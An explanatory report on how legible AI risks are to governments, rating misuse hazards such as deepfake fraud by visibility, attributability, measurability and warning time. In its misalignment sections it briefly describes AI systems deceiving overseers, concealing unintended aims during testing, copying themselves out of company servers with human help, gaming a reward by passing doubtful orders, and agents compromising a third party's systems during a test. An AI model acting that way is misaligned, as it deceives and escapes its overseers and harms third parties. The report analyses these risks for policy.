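# How legible are the risks of AI? Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk compared

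## What a legible risk is, and the four sources of AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in many ways. Criminals clone voices to steal money, self-driving cars crash, employers replace staff with software, and some researchers expect that advanced systems could one day slip out of human control. A government can easily see the harms that have a victim, a date and someone to sue. Others build up over years with no obvious culprit, or show few signs until late. The legibility of a risk is how easily the people who could act on it can see it, trace it to a cause, measure it and anticipate it. Legibility is separate from severity, so the risks that are easiest to see are not necessarily the most serious.

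The difference matters because governments have to decide before the evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data leaves people exposed. The wait is longer for some risks than for others. Officials can learn about fraud from police reports, but they receive no similar reports when people slowly lose influence over institutions.

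### Legible to whom

The political scientist James C. Scott gave legibility its political sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He began by asking why states so often quarrel with people who move around, such as nomads and runaway serfs. He came to see efforts to settle them as a way to arrange a population so that officials could tax it, conscript from it and keep it from rebelling. Scott calls the premodern state "partially blind" because it knew little about who its subjects were, what they owned or what their fields yielded. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights helped officials learn these things.

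Scott's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online symposium on the book, describes a small Connecticut road whose local names are clear to residents but could confuse an outsider who has to find it. The road joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. An ambulance dispatcher would be confused, since several other towns nearby have a Durham Road of their own. On state maps, the road is Route 77.

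Two more of Scott's observations apply to AI. First, illegibility can benefit some people. Local elites kept their communities opaque to the central government to resist its demands, and Tuscans stalled when Florence tried to record every household in 1427. An AI developer that holds the only test results for its own system is in a similar position, whether or not it takes advantage of it. Second, measuring one feature draws attention away from the others. Foresters in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony measured forests by their timber yield, then replanted them to suit that measure, in straight rows of a single species. Yields were good for nearly a century, until the soil was depleted. A government that counts reported AI incidents will likewise learn most about the kinds of harm that people report.

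In November 2025 Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, applied the word "legible" to safety problems. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a blind spot that many people share. He regards this as a spectrum and uses two classes only for simplicity. He was arguing about which problems researchers should work on, and his usage includes a prediction that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they understand remains open. The definition above leaves out that prediction because, if "legible" already meant "likely to make leaders hold back", the claim that governments deal with legible risks first would be nearly true by definition, and no law or company decision could count against it.

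Days later, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai listed the audiences separately: AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers, their advisers (including future AI advisers) and the general public. He doubted that anyone could make all of his problems legible to all of them. These audiences see different evidence. An engineer who reads training logs may notice a system exploiting a flaw in its scoring months before anyone outside the company hears of it. A regulator sees what the law requires the company to hand over. A voter sees the news and perhaps a colleague's redundancy notice, which the training logs don't show. A risk can therefore be legible to one audience and not to another. From here on, "legible" means legible to a government unless another audience is named.

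### Misuse, accident and structure

People usually classify AI risks by where the harm comes from. By 2019 the prevailing division was between misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought this division useful but incomplete, and added a third category, structure.

In their account, misuse is people using AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking video to disrupt politics or turning a drone into a flying bomb. People who worry about misuse look for ways to keep powerful tools from those who would abuse them. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and hits something. Engineers look for technical remedies that make a system's workings easier to inspect and its behaviour more robust when conditions change.

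Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both views consider only the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the tool or the system going wrong. They gave the example of the First World War. Nobody misused Europe's railways, and the trains ran as designed. Yet on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, the railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all.

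Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from misuse and accident by asking whether the risk would change if one agent behaved differently. Denying a malicious user access would sharply reduce the chance of misuse, and giving an engineer more patience or skill would do the same for an accident. A risk has a structural cause if it would stay about the same no matter which single agent behaved differently. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

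Nuclear deterrence is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example. It depends on each state's confidence that it could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines that used to be safe from detection, a state could fear for its weapons and escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The war that followed might not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. The example illustrates the test well, because even if one state had a calmer leader, the leaders of other states would be as nervous as before.

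Structural conditions also affect AI. Competition and career pressure shape how people build and deploy systems, as they did before the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. A harm of this kind looks like an ordinary accident until someone asks why the engineers took the risk, so it is hard to classify as either an accident or a structural risk.

### Why misalignment is no longer a kind of accident

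The 2019 division has no separate category for misalignment, in which an AI system competently pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. At the time, misalignment counted as accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour and listed a wrongly specified objective as one cause. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) kept the three-part division and sorted harms by whether the system works as intended and whether its operator means harm. A system with the wrong aim is not working as intended, so misalignment again falls under accident.

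*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes from misalignment. The paper, which Dafoe co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. It names four areas of risk, which are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and groups risks together when similar measures work against them. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, works against mistakes. Passing a test proves much less when a system has an unintended aim and is capable enough to conceal it, so Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat such a system as an untrusted insider.

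Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the contrast in terms of competence: a model can fail at something people want, or succeed at something they do not want. The two problems need different remedies, which the old category obscured. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, since a more capable system makes fewer of them. Greater capability does not by itself correct a wrong aim, and it makes the system better at pursuing that aim.

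There is also a reason to keep misalignment separate from misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think an approach could in principle avoid this. A system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. A government that put both risks under one heading could record progress even if it had reduced one and increased the other.

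The table defines the four sources of AI risk for the rest of this report. The first three examples come from Shah and colleagues, who call accidents "mistakes", and the last comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help |
| Accident | Harm from an AI system that fails at its task through error, poor design or careless use | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance |
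| Misalignment | An AI system competently pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend | A system gives answers that convince its human overseers, although it has the information that they are wrong |
| Structural risk | Harm that arises from incentives and institutions and would remain if any single actor behaved differently | Better tracking of missiles and submarines pushes states towards early escalation |

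Other schemes divide the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues use malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treats accidents as something that makes all three worse. Chin, who surveyed more than a dozen such schemes, found the categorisation "fairly subjective", which seems right. The four-part scheme is useful mainly because it separates risks that need different remedies.

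### Do the categories hold?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger thinks that the two oldest categories of AI risk, accident and misuse, do damage. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) Calling a disaster an accident, he argues, absolves the people who built and released the technology, even though they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted the result, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects disaster to come from somewhat selfish people who accept a little extra risk to everyone for a large gain to themselves. He therefore considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change. He mainly objects to treating accident and misuse as if together they covered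 every case.

Some of the replies to Krueger's post were about blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excused everyone, since it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger granted the point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think more careful developers would be enough, when incentives push developers to take less care. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended a distinction between catastrophes that the people who switched on an AI wanted and those they did not. He said newcomers tend to assume that any talk of extinction must mean the wanted kind. But he agreed that "accident" and "misuse" don't cover every case, such as a war in which two countries both use advanced AI and humanity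 dies in the crossfire.

Some of this dispute is about what "accident" connotes, and a definition can settle that part. In the table's sense, an accident may be entirely somebody's fault. Krueger's other point still holds under this definition: a wide range of conduct lies between malice and bad luck. The law already has names for these distinctions. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, lists them: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and accident. Incentives can also cause harm without anyone behaving badly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because the drift works through the procedures themselves. Such a failure would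 be an accident with a structural cause. The argument relies on an analogy with three earlier technological disasters, so it is better evidence that such drift can happen than that it is happening at AI companies.

The best reply to the objection is that a category can mark the main cause of a harm without excluding other causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. In a later comment, its author considers sorting risks by whether they are mostly incompetence, malice or incentives, but doubts the idea because it is unclear what "mostly" means. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which is both misalignment and misuse.

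The sources of risk can overlap in a single incident. Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI agent to check prescriptions. A drug ring forges prescriptions with an image generator and orders opioids. Because of a fault in how it reads registration numbers, the agent accepts those of retired doctors. No pharmacist looks at the orders, because the pharmacy dropped that check when its rivals began to deliver within the hour. Fifty thousand tablets end up being sold illegally. The police would call this misuse, the engineers who found the fault would call it an accident, and an economist would point to the race for faster delivery.

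The one-agent test does not decide between them. Arresting the ring, repairing the agent or bringing back the pharmacist would each keep these fifty thousand tablets in the warehouse, so the harm is not structural. But the test gives the opposite answer for forged prescriptions across the whole trade, because another ring would place the orders, or the same ring would move to a competitor that has no pharmacist either. Someone therefore has to decide whether the harm is one delivery or the whole pattern before the test can give a definite answer. If the agent instead read the numbers correctly but had learned to let doubtful orders through because its training rewarded filled orders, the accident would become misalignment, the fourth source, although the parcels would look exactly the same from outside.

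Rating "misuse" or "structural risk" as a whole would therefore be a mistake. Chin offers a better model, characterising six particular hazards on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, and whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback loops. None of the seven measures how easily anyone can see the harm coming, so rating legibility requires different dimensions. But this report also rates particular hazards, and uses the source as a label for the main cause. A hazard gets a low rating if, for instance, nobody can put an agreed number on it, not simply because it is structural. The ratings will show whether structural hazards are harder to see than the rest.

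## Visibility, attributability, measurability and warning time

Legibility is made up of four properties, and each needs an exact definition before anyone can rate a hazard on it.

Visibility is whether people outside the organisation that caused a harm notice it when it occurs. A harm that only a developer's own engineers know about is invisible in this sense. Attributability is whether someone can trace the harm to a particular AI system and to a person or organisation accountable for it. Measurability is whether anyone can put the size or likelihood of the harm in numbers that independent parties would agree on. Warning time is the time between the first credible sign of a harm and the point after which nobody can prevent or reverse it.

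Each property gets a rating from 1 (least legible) to 5 (most legible) on a scale created for this report. Rating takes judgement, and two careful people could easily differ by a point on the same hazard. A hazard that falls between two descriptions in the table gets a 2 or a 4. The numbers only rank hazards, so a 4 does not mean twice as legible as a 2.

| Property | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
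| Visibility | Outsiders do not notice the harm | Some outsiders notice, usually victims or specialists, and often late | The public learns of the harm within days |
| Attributability | Nobody can connect the harm to a particular system | Investigators can identify the system, but not who must answer for it, or they need years to do both | Investigators can soon name both the system and the party that must answer for it |
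| Measurability | Estimates are matters of opinion, with no agreed method behind them | Counts or estimates exist, but they miss many cases or differ widely | Independent parties reach much the same figure |
| Warning time | No credible sign comes before it is too late | Signs come early but are ambiguous, or are clear but leave barely enough time to respond | Clear signs leave far more time than a response takes |

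### Why a single rating would mislead

The four properties do not rise and fall together, so one number is not enough to describe how legible a risk is. The evidence comes from hazards outside AI, some of which have a century of records.

People can see a cancer cluster but usually cannot trace its cause. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines a cluster as a greater-than-expected number of cancer cases in a group of people in one area over a set period. *Cancer Cluster Investigations* points out that this definition does not require the cases to have a common cause. For *Cancer clusters in the USA*, Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012) gathered the public reports of 428 investigations that state and federal agencies had carried out since 1990, after residents suspected that their community had too much cancer. The residents' concerns covered 567 types or groups of cancer.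 Agencies confirmed an increase in 72 of them, found some link to a suspected exposure in three, and established a clear cause in one.

The clear case was a cluster of pleural cancer, which affects the lining of the lungs, around Charleston, South Carolina. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, and doctors already knew that asbestos gave shipyard workers this disease. The other two links were much weaker. One held only for boys and the other only for girls. Goodman and colleagues repeat several reasons why such investigations fail: the clusters are small, the suspected exposures are vague, and investigators choose which population to study after they have seen where the cases are. A confirmed cluster might score 4 for visibility but only 1 for attributability. Most suspected clusters would score lower on visibility too, because residents had noticed real illness but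 no one had confirmed an excess of it.

Asbestos has nearly the opposite profile. It causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The disease is normally very rare and asbestos is its main cause, so a doctor who finds it has good reason to suspect asbestos. Commercial mining began in Canada in 1879, but it was 1960 when researchers in South Africa published the histories of 47 patients, all but two of whom had earlier contact with asbestos. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, attributes the delay to the tumour appearing on average about 40 years after a person first breathes the dust. It describes a London surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 after being exposed to damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the hospital where he trained between 1966 and 1973. His family won £1.15 million in 2000. Mesothelioma would have scored at most 2 for visibility before 1960,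 and 4 for attributability soon afterwards.

Asbestos also causes lung cancer, which is much harder to trace to asbestos because smoking causes it too. Attributability therefore depends partly on how many other things could have caused the same harm. A lost job is harder to attribute to AI than a cloned voice on the telephone, because people lose jobs for many other reasons.

The probability of earthquakes can be estimated, but individual earthquakes come without warning. The US Geological Survey (USGS) gave a 72% probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region before 2043 (*Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, 2016). *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* (White, 2026) reports a new USGS figure of 74% over 30 years. Yet no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and USGS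 does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future (*PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert*, 2018). The seismologist Lucy Jones told White that the next one could come in a hundred years or tomorrow. A 4 for measurability is safer than a 5 because both probabilities come from the same agency, and warning time for any particular earthquake is a 1.

### What the ratings keep apart

Some ideas that sound alike need separate treatment, or a hazard will get credit for legibility that it lacks.

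A harm can be visible without being attributable, meaning that people can see the harm but not its cause. People in a town with many cancer cases can see the illness, but they ask the health agency to find the cause. Likewise, someone may know that a bank has refused her a loan but not that software made the decision.

Attributing a harm requires identifying both the system that caused it and the party answerable for it, and the second can take far longer. In 1965 researchers published a study of 76 mesothelioma patients from the London Hospital's records. Over half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of one asbestos factory. The study settled a good deal about where the disease came from, but Gee and Greenberg note that people who had breathed the dust as children near a factory did not win claims against Turner Brothers,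 a large British asbestos firm, until 30 years later. In the online pharmacy case described earlier, an engineer with the logs might identify the faulty agent in an hour. The pharmacy and the developer could then argue for years over which of them was liable, so a hazard like this scores a 3.

Measuring a risk means estimating its probability, which requires more than counting incidents. Counts can rise simply because detection improves. USGS explains that the main earthquake catalogue lists more earthquakes in recent years because there are more instruments to detect them, not because the earth is more active. AI incident databases can also grow through better detection. A count also has to be compared with an expected rate. Nineteen cases of pleural cancer near Charleston meant little until investigators calculated that the rate was four times what statewide figures predicted.

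Estimating a probability does not require many past disasters in the same place. Seismologists can estimate the chance of a large Bay Area earthquake because they have maps of the faults, data from other earthquakes and a model that combines them. Experts can also offer percentages for a catastrophe that has never happened anywhere and for which nobody has a tested model, but these are opinions, and if the experts disagree widely, no record can settle the matter. The hazard then gets a 1 for measurability, even if many people have published figures for it.

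### The margin for a response

Warning time means little without knowing how long a response takes. A few seconds' notice of shaking is enough to get under a table and useless for strengthening a bridge. The 74% forecast works the other way round. It tells nobody when to leave the building, but it gives a city decades in which to make the building safer, which is where the USGS concentrates its efforts. The useful quantity is the margin:

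M = W − R

W is the warning time, R is the time from when institutions start responding until their measure takes effect, and M is W minus R. Institutions that start at the first sign will finish with time to spare if M is positive, but too late if M is negative.

For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, assigns levels to its models' most dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. This was the first launch it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated a model "Critical" for the first time. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human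 directing it step by step. W is the 208 days between the two dates.

For R, take California's SB 53, which requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), an entry in a bill tracker, shows that a senator introduced it on 7 January 2025 and that it became law on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin notes in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). That makes R 359 days, and so

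M = 208 − 359 = −151 days.

If a legislator had introduced a bill like SB 53 on the day of the "High" launch, and it had moved at the same speed, it would have applied from 30 January 2027, 151 days after the "Critical" designation. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, so this calculation is about the speed of legislation and is not evidence that SB 53 came late.

Both inputs depend on choices. According to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law*, SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a more sweeping bill that the same senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction, R is nearly two years. New York was slower than California at the final stage, from signature to taking effect. Its governor had signed the RAISE Act by 19 December 2025, when the bill's sponsor announced it in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety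 Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). She signed a final version in March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. The 378 days from the first signature to that date are longer than W, even without the months of debate.

A developer can act much faster than a legislature. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks that summer and delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. If a developer needs 30 days to do this, it has 178 days to spare (M = 208 − 30). But such measures bind only the company that takes them, and OpenAI itself judged that its safeguards were good enough.

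The starting date matters just as much. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. If that was the first credible sign, W shrinks to 25 days and even the 30-day developer misses by five days. OpenAI's earlier *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* had predicted that models would cross the "High" threshold "in the near future", and counting from that prediction would make W longer. For the margin for a law like SB 53 to reach zero, W would have to start on 7 September 2025.

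A more basic limit of the example is that it dates a capability level rather than a harm. Warning time ends when nobody can prevent or reverse the damage, and that did not happen on 1 September. OpenAI had not yet released Astra. An attack using such abilities might come much later, or defenders might use the same abilities to repair the flaws first. Harm can also occur before a model is labelled "Critical". In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had compromised a third party's systems during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, so this harm came from models without the "Critical" label. The 208 days measure how quickly one company's assessments changed, and they stand in for W here because the dates are public and exact.

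R has a similar gap, because a law can apply for years without changing much. Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations led to two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The 359 days end on the date SB 53 took effect, and it may be some time before anyone knows how well the law works.

### Long warnings and clear ones

In late August 1854 cholera broke out around Golden Square in London and killed about 500 people in ten days. The physician John Snow found that almost all of the 83 people who had died there by 5 September had drawn their water from the Broad Street pump. On 7 September he recommended removing the pump's handle, and the authorities did so the next day. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of 14 hazards that governments had once considered harmless, contrasts this with asbestos. The factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos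 dust was injuring British workers, but it was 1998 before the British government decided to ban white asbestos.

By length of warning alone, asbestos should have been the easier problem. Snow's warning was better in a different respect. It was hardly settled science: the Royal College of Physicians had called his theory of cholera untenable, and 30 years passed before Robert Koch identified the bacterium. But it named one pump and one cheap remedy, and if Snow had been wrong the cost would have been some annoyed residents. (The outbreak was already declining, so the story is better evidence of a quick decision than of how many lives the decision saved.)

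Early signs that asbestos caused disease could each be explained away. In 1906 the doctor who had seen the first recorded case of asbestos lung disease gave evidence to a government inquiry. His patient had said that the ten people working in the room when he arrived were all dead except himself. Gee and Greenberg report that nobody checked this. The doctor also told the inquiry that employers now took more care over dust, so new cases were less likely, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Official inquiries in the following decade found too little evidence to act. It was not until 1930 that a study of 363 workers found lung scarring in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more and in none of those employed for under four.

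Gee and Greenberg call the underlying problem the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By then, factories have usually become less dusty, so an employer can blame the deaths on old conditions and say the new ones are safe. Nobody can refute this for another 20 to 40 years, and by then the employer can make the same argument again. AI developers could use this argument on a shorter cycle. They replace their models within months, so evidence of a harm that takes several years to appear will always concern a model they have already replaced.

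Ambiguity reduces the margin because R includes the time that institutions spend deciding whether to act. A hazard might come with ten years of warning and have a remedy that takes two years to put in place. If the signs stay ambiguous for nine years and the government waits until they are clear, R is eleven years and M is minus one year. A hazard with the same remedy and three years of clear warning has a margin of plus one year.

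How long the ambiguity lasts depends on who has to be convinced. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, more than a decade before Britain regulated the dust. An insurer can refuse cover because the odds are poor, but a regulator usually needs something closer to proof before imposing costs on an industry.

Acting on weak signs also has drawbacks. Swarms of small earthquakes, rising radon levels and strange animal behaviour sometimes precede a large earthquake, but usually nothing follows. USGS describes people in China who slept outdoors because of such signs and survived the earthquake that came. The next large earthquake there had no precursors and killed thousands. A city that evacuated for every swarm would usually do so needlessly, and people would stop following the evacuation orders.

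*Late lessons* is weak evidence on how often early warnings are right, because its editors chose hazards that had turned out to be real. They asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms to include, but found none that they considered suitable. That is striking, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The harm that delay can do is a stronger argument for acting early. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared some 34,000 of 52,600 victims.

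A positive margin means there is time to act, but even a clear warning does not guarantee that anyone will. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain did not fully ban it for another 34 years. The study's conclusions include many examples of authorities ignoring what the European Environment Agency called "loud and late" warnings. One reason, according to the preface, is that prevention has tangible costs that fall soon and on identifiable parties, while the costs of doing nothing usually come later and are more spread out.

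The rating for warning time depends on both the length and the clarity of the warning. A hazard whose signs have accumulated for decades can score at most 3 if a reasonable official could still read them as harmless.

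## Misuse: from deepfake fraud to biological weapons

Misuse always has a culprit and usually a victim, and police were investigating many of its forms before criminals had AI. This should make it the easiest source of AI risk to see, but culprits have a reason to hide, and some kinds of misuse have no recorded cases. The table gives ratings for three hazards that cover the range of misuse: deepfake fraud, cyberattacks that use AI, and biological weapons built with AI's help.

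| Hazard | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

### Deepfake fraud

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or voice that imitates a real person. In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message concerned a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had doubts but put them aside after a video call with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. Over about a week he sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he contacted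 headquarters, according to Business Insider India. The police received a report on 29 January, after the money had gone.

The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes the fraud without naming the company. The police believed that the fraudster had made the video in advance from public recordings of the financial officer. Nobody on the call interacted with the employee, although early press accounts had suggested a conversation with several deepfaked people. The fraudster gave the instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

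AI's only role in this fraud was therefore to overcome the employee's doubts. Any fraudster of the past 20 years could have sent the first message and the later ones. It is reasonable to attribute the Arup loss to AI, because the video call seems to have persuaded the employee. That reasoning is harder to apply to fraud in general, since people also fall for false messages from the boss when there is no video.

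Visibility gets a 4 because victims of fraud usually find out that their money is missing, and large cases reach the public quickly. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported the Arup case on 5 February, a week after the report to the police, although the company's name came out only in May. The score is below 5 because many victims tell nobody, and some never learn that the face or voice was synthetic.

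### How much of the loss is due to AI

The newest official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers online crime reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The report labels 22,364 complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to online crime that year. These figures don't show a trend because no earlier edition had a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

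The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A victim who takes a cloned voice for a real one will not mention AI, so the figure misses that loss. The FBI suspects that this happens often in investment fraud, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8.6 billion in losses. The figure can also include fraud committed without AI, since someone who bought fake shares in an AI company might well mention AI in the complaint.

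The $893 million includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages or kept up thousands of conversations at once, so it does not measure losses to deepfakes alone. "Distress" scams, in which criminals may clone a relative's voice to ask for money urgently, account for just over $5 million. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the complaints and about $799 million of the losses.

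Some categories are so small that one case could greatly change their totals. The Arup fraud resembles what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Victims who complained to the IC3 lost over $3 billion this way in 2025. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI, and those involved losses of $30 million. A loss the size of Arup's would equal 85% of that amount.

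Unreported fraud is a larger source of error. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams and crimes at $119 billion a year or more, about seven times the $16.6 billion that the IC3 recorded for 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, estimates that true losses among people aged 60 and over could be anywhere from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The eightfold gap comes from the choice of method. These estimates measure money lost to fraud with and without AI, not the share of victims who stay silent. Victims of a convincing fake might report less often than others because they are embarrassed, or more often because the sums are large.

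At least 13 US federal agencies work against scams but share no definition of one, according to *Consumer Protection*, Bagdoyan's (2026) testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The government also has no single estimate of how many scams there are or what they cost. The auditors recommended a common definition and a joint estimate, but the FBI disagreed.

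Hong Kong has counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023 and found surprisingly few cases. In 2024, a legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of that year. The police had received one such case in that quarter, and three since they began counting. The two figures may measure different things, such as attempts and completed frauds. In July 2026, another legislator asked how many blackmail cases involved deepfakes, and the police had no figure. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* explains that AI is a tool for committing blackmail and not a separate crime, so the police don't record its use. That is sensible for criminal law, but it means police records can't show how much blackmail depends on AI.

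A measurability score of 3 fits this evidence. Real counts exist, unlike for most AI hazards, but they miss many cases, and attempts to correct them differ widely.

### Why the money is easier to trace than the thief

Each of Arup's 15 transfers had a date, an amount and a receiving account. The person behind them was much harder to find, because a fraudster can collect money through accounts in other people's names. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* describes a crackdown on people who ran such accounts for scammers. In the largest case, a senior director at a multinational had sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the company's chief executive. An arrested account holder may not be the person who planned the fraud.

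Hong Kong police arrested nine people, including the alleged mastermind, in the first of the city's three deepfake cases. They suspected a local syndicate of stealing identities and using a face-swapping program to apply for loans. That case involved HK$200,000. As of June 2024, the police had not solved the Arup case, which involved a thousand times as much.

Fraudsters are harder to find when they operate from far away. The FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work, so the person messaging the victim may have been trafficked. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announces charges against two people and says that investigators had frozen $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 websites. Governments can make more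 arrests when they cooperate. In April 2026 the FBI, the Dubai police and China's Ministry of Public Security jointly closed at least nine scam centres and arrested at least 276 people, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). These operations targeted investment fraud in general, and deepfakes are only one of the tools used in it.

The government's reply on the Arup case also does not name the AI software used, although the police knew where the fraudster had found the original recordings. The score of 3 reflects the mix of local cases that police can solve within a year and foreign cases that may stay open indefinitely.

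Warning time looks short to a victim of deepfake fraud, since a transfer can be beyond recovery within hours. But a government sees many cases, and the early ones serve as a warning about the rest. For example, the face-swapping arrests came five months before the message to Arup. A company could also adopt a remedy in a day by following the Hong Kong police's advice to telephone and check before acting on a video or audio request for money.

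Wider measures can work within a year or two. Australia set up a national centre that pools scam data from government, police and industry. Reported losses there from all scams fell by 13.1% from 2022 to 2023, according to Bagdoyan, though other factors might have contributed. Warning time gets a 4 rather than a 5 because criminals adapt and many people never hear the advice. Hong Kong's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025, worth HK$145 million, used a deepfake of someone the victim knew, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*.

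### AI-enabled cyberattack

The victim of a deepfake sees or hears what the AI system produced, but in a cyberattack the system may run entirely on the attacker's side, so the victim sees only an intrusion that could equally have come from a human.

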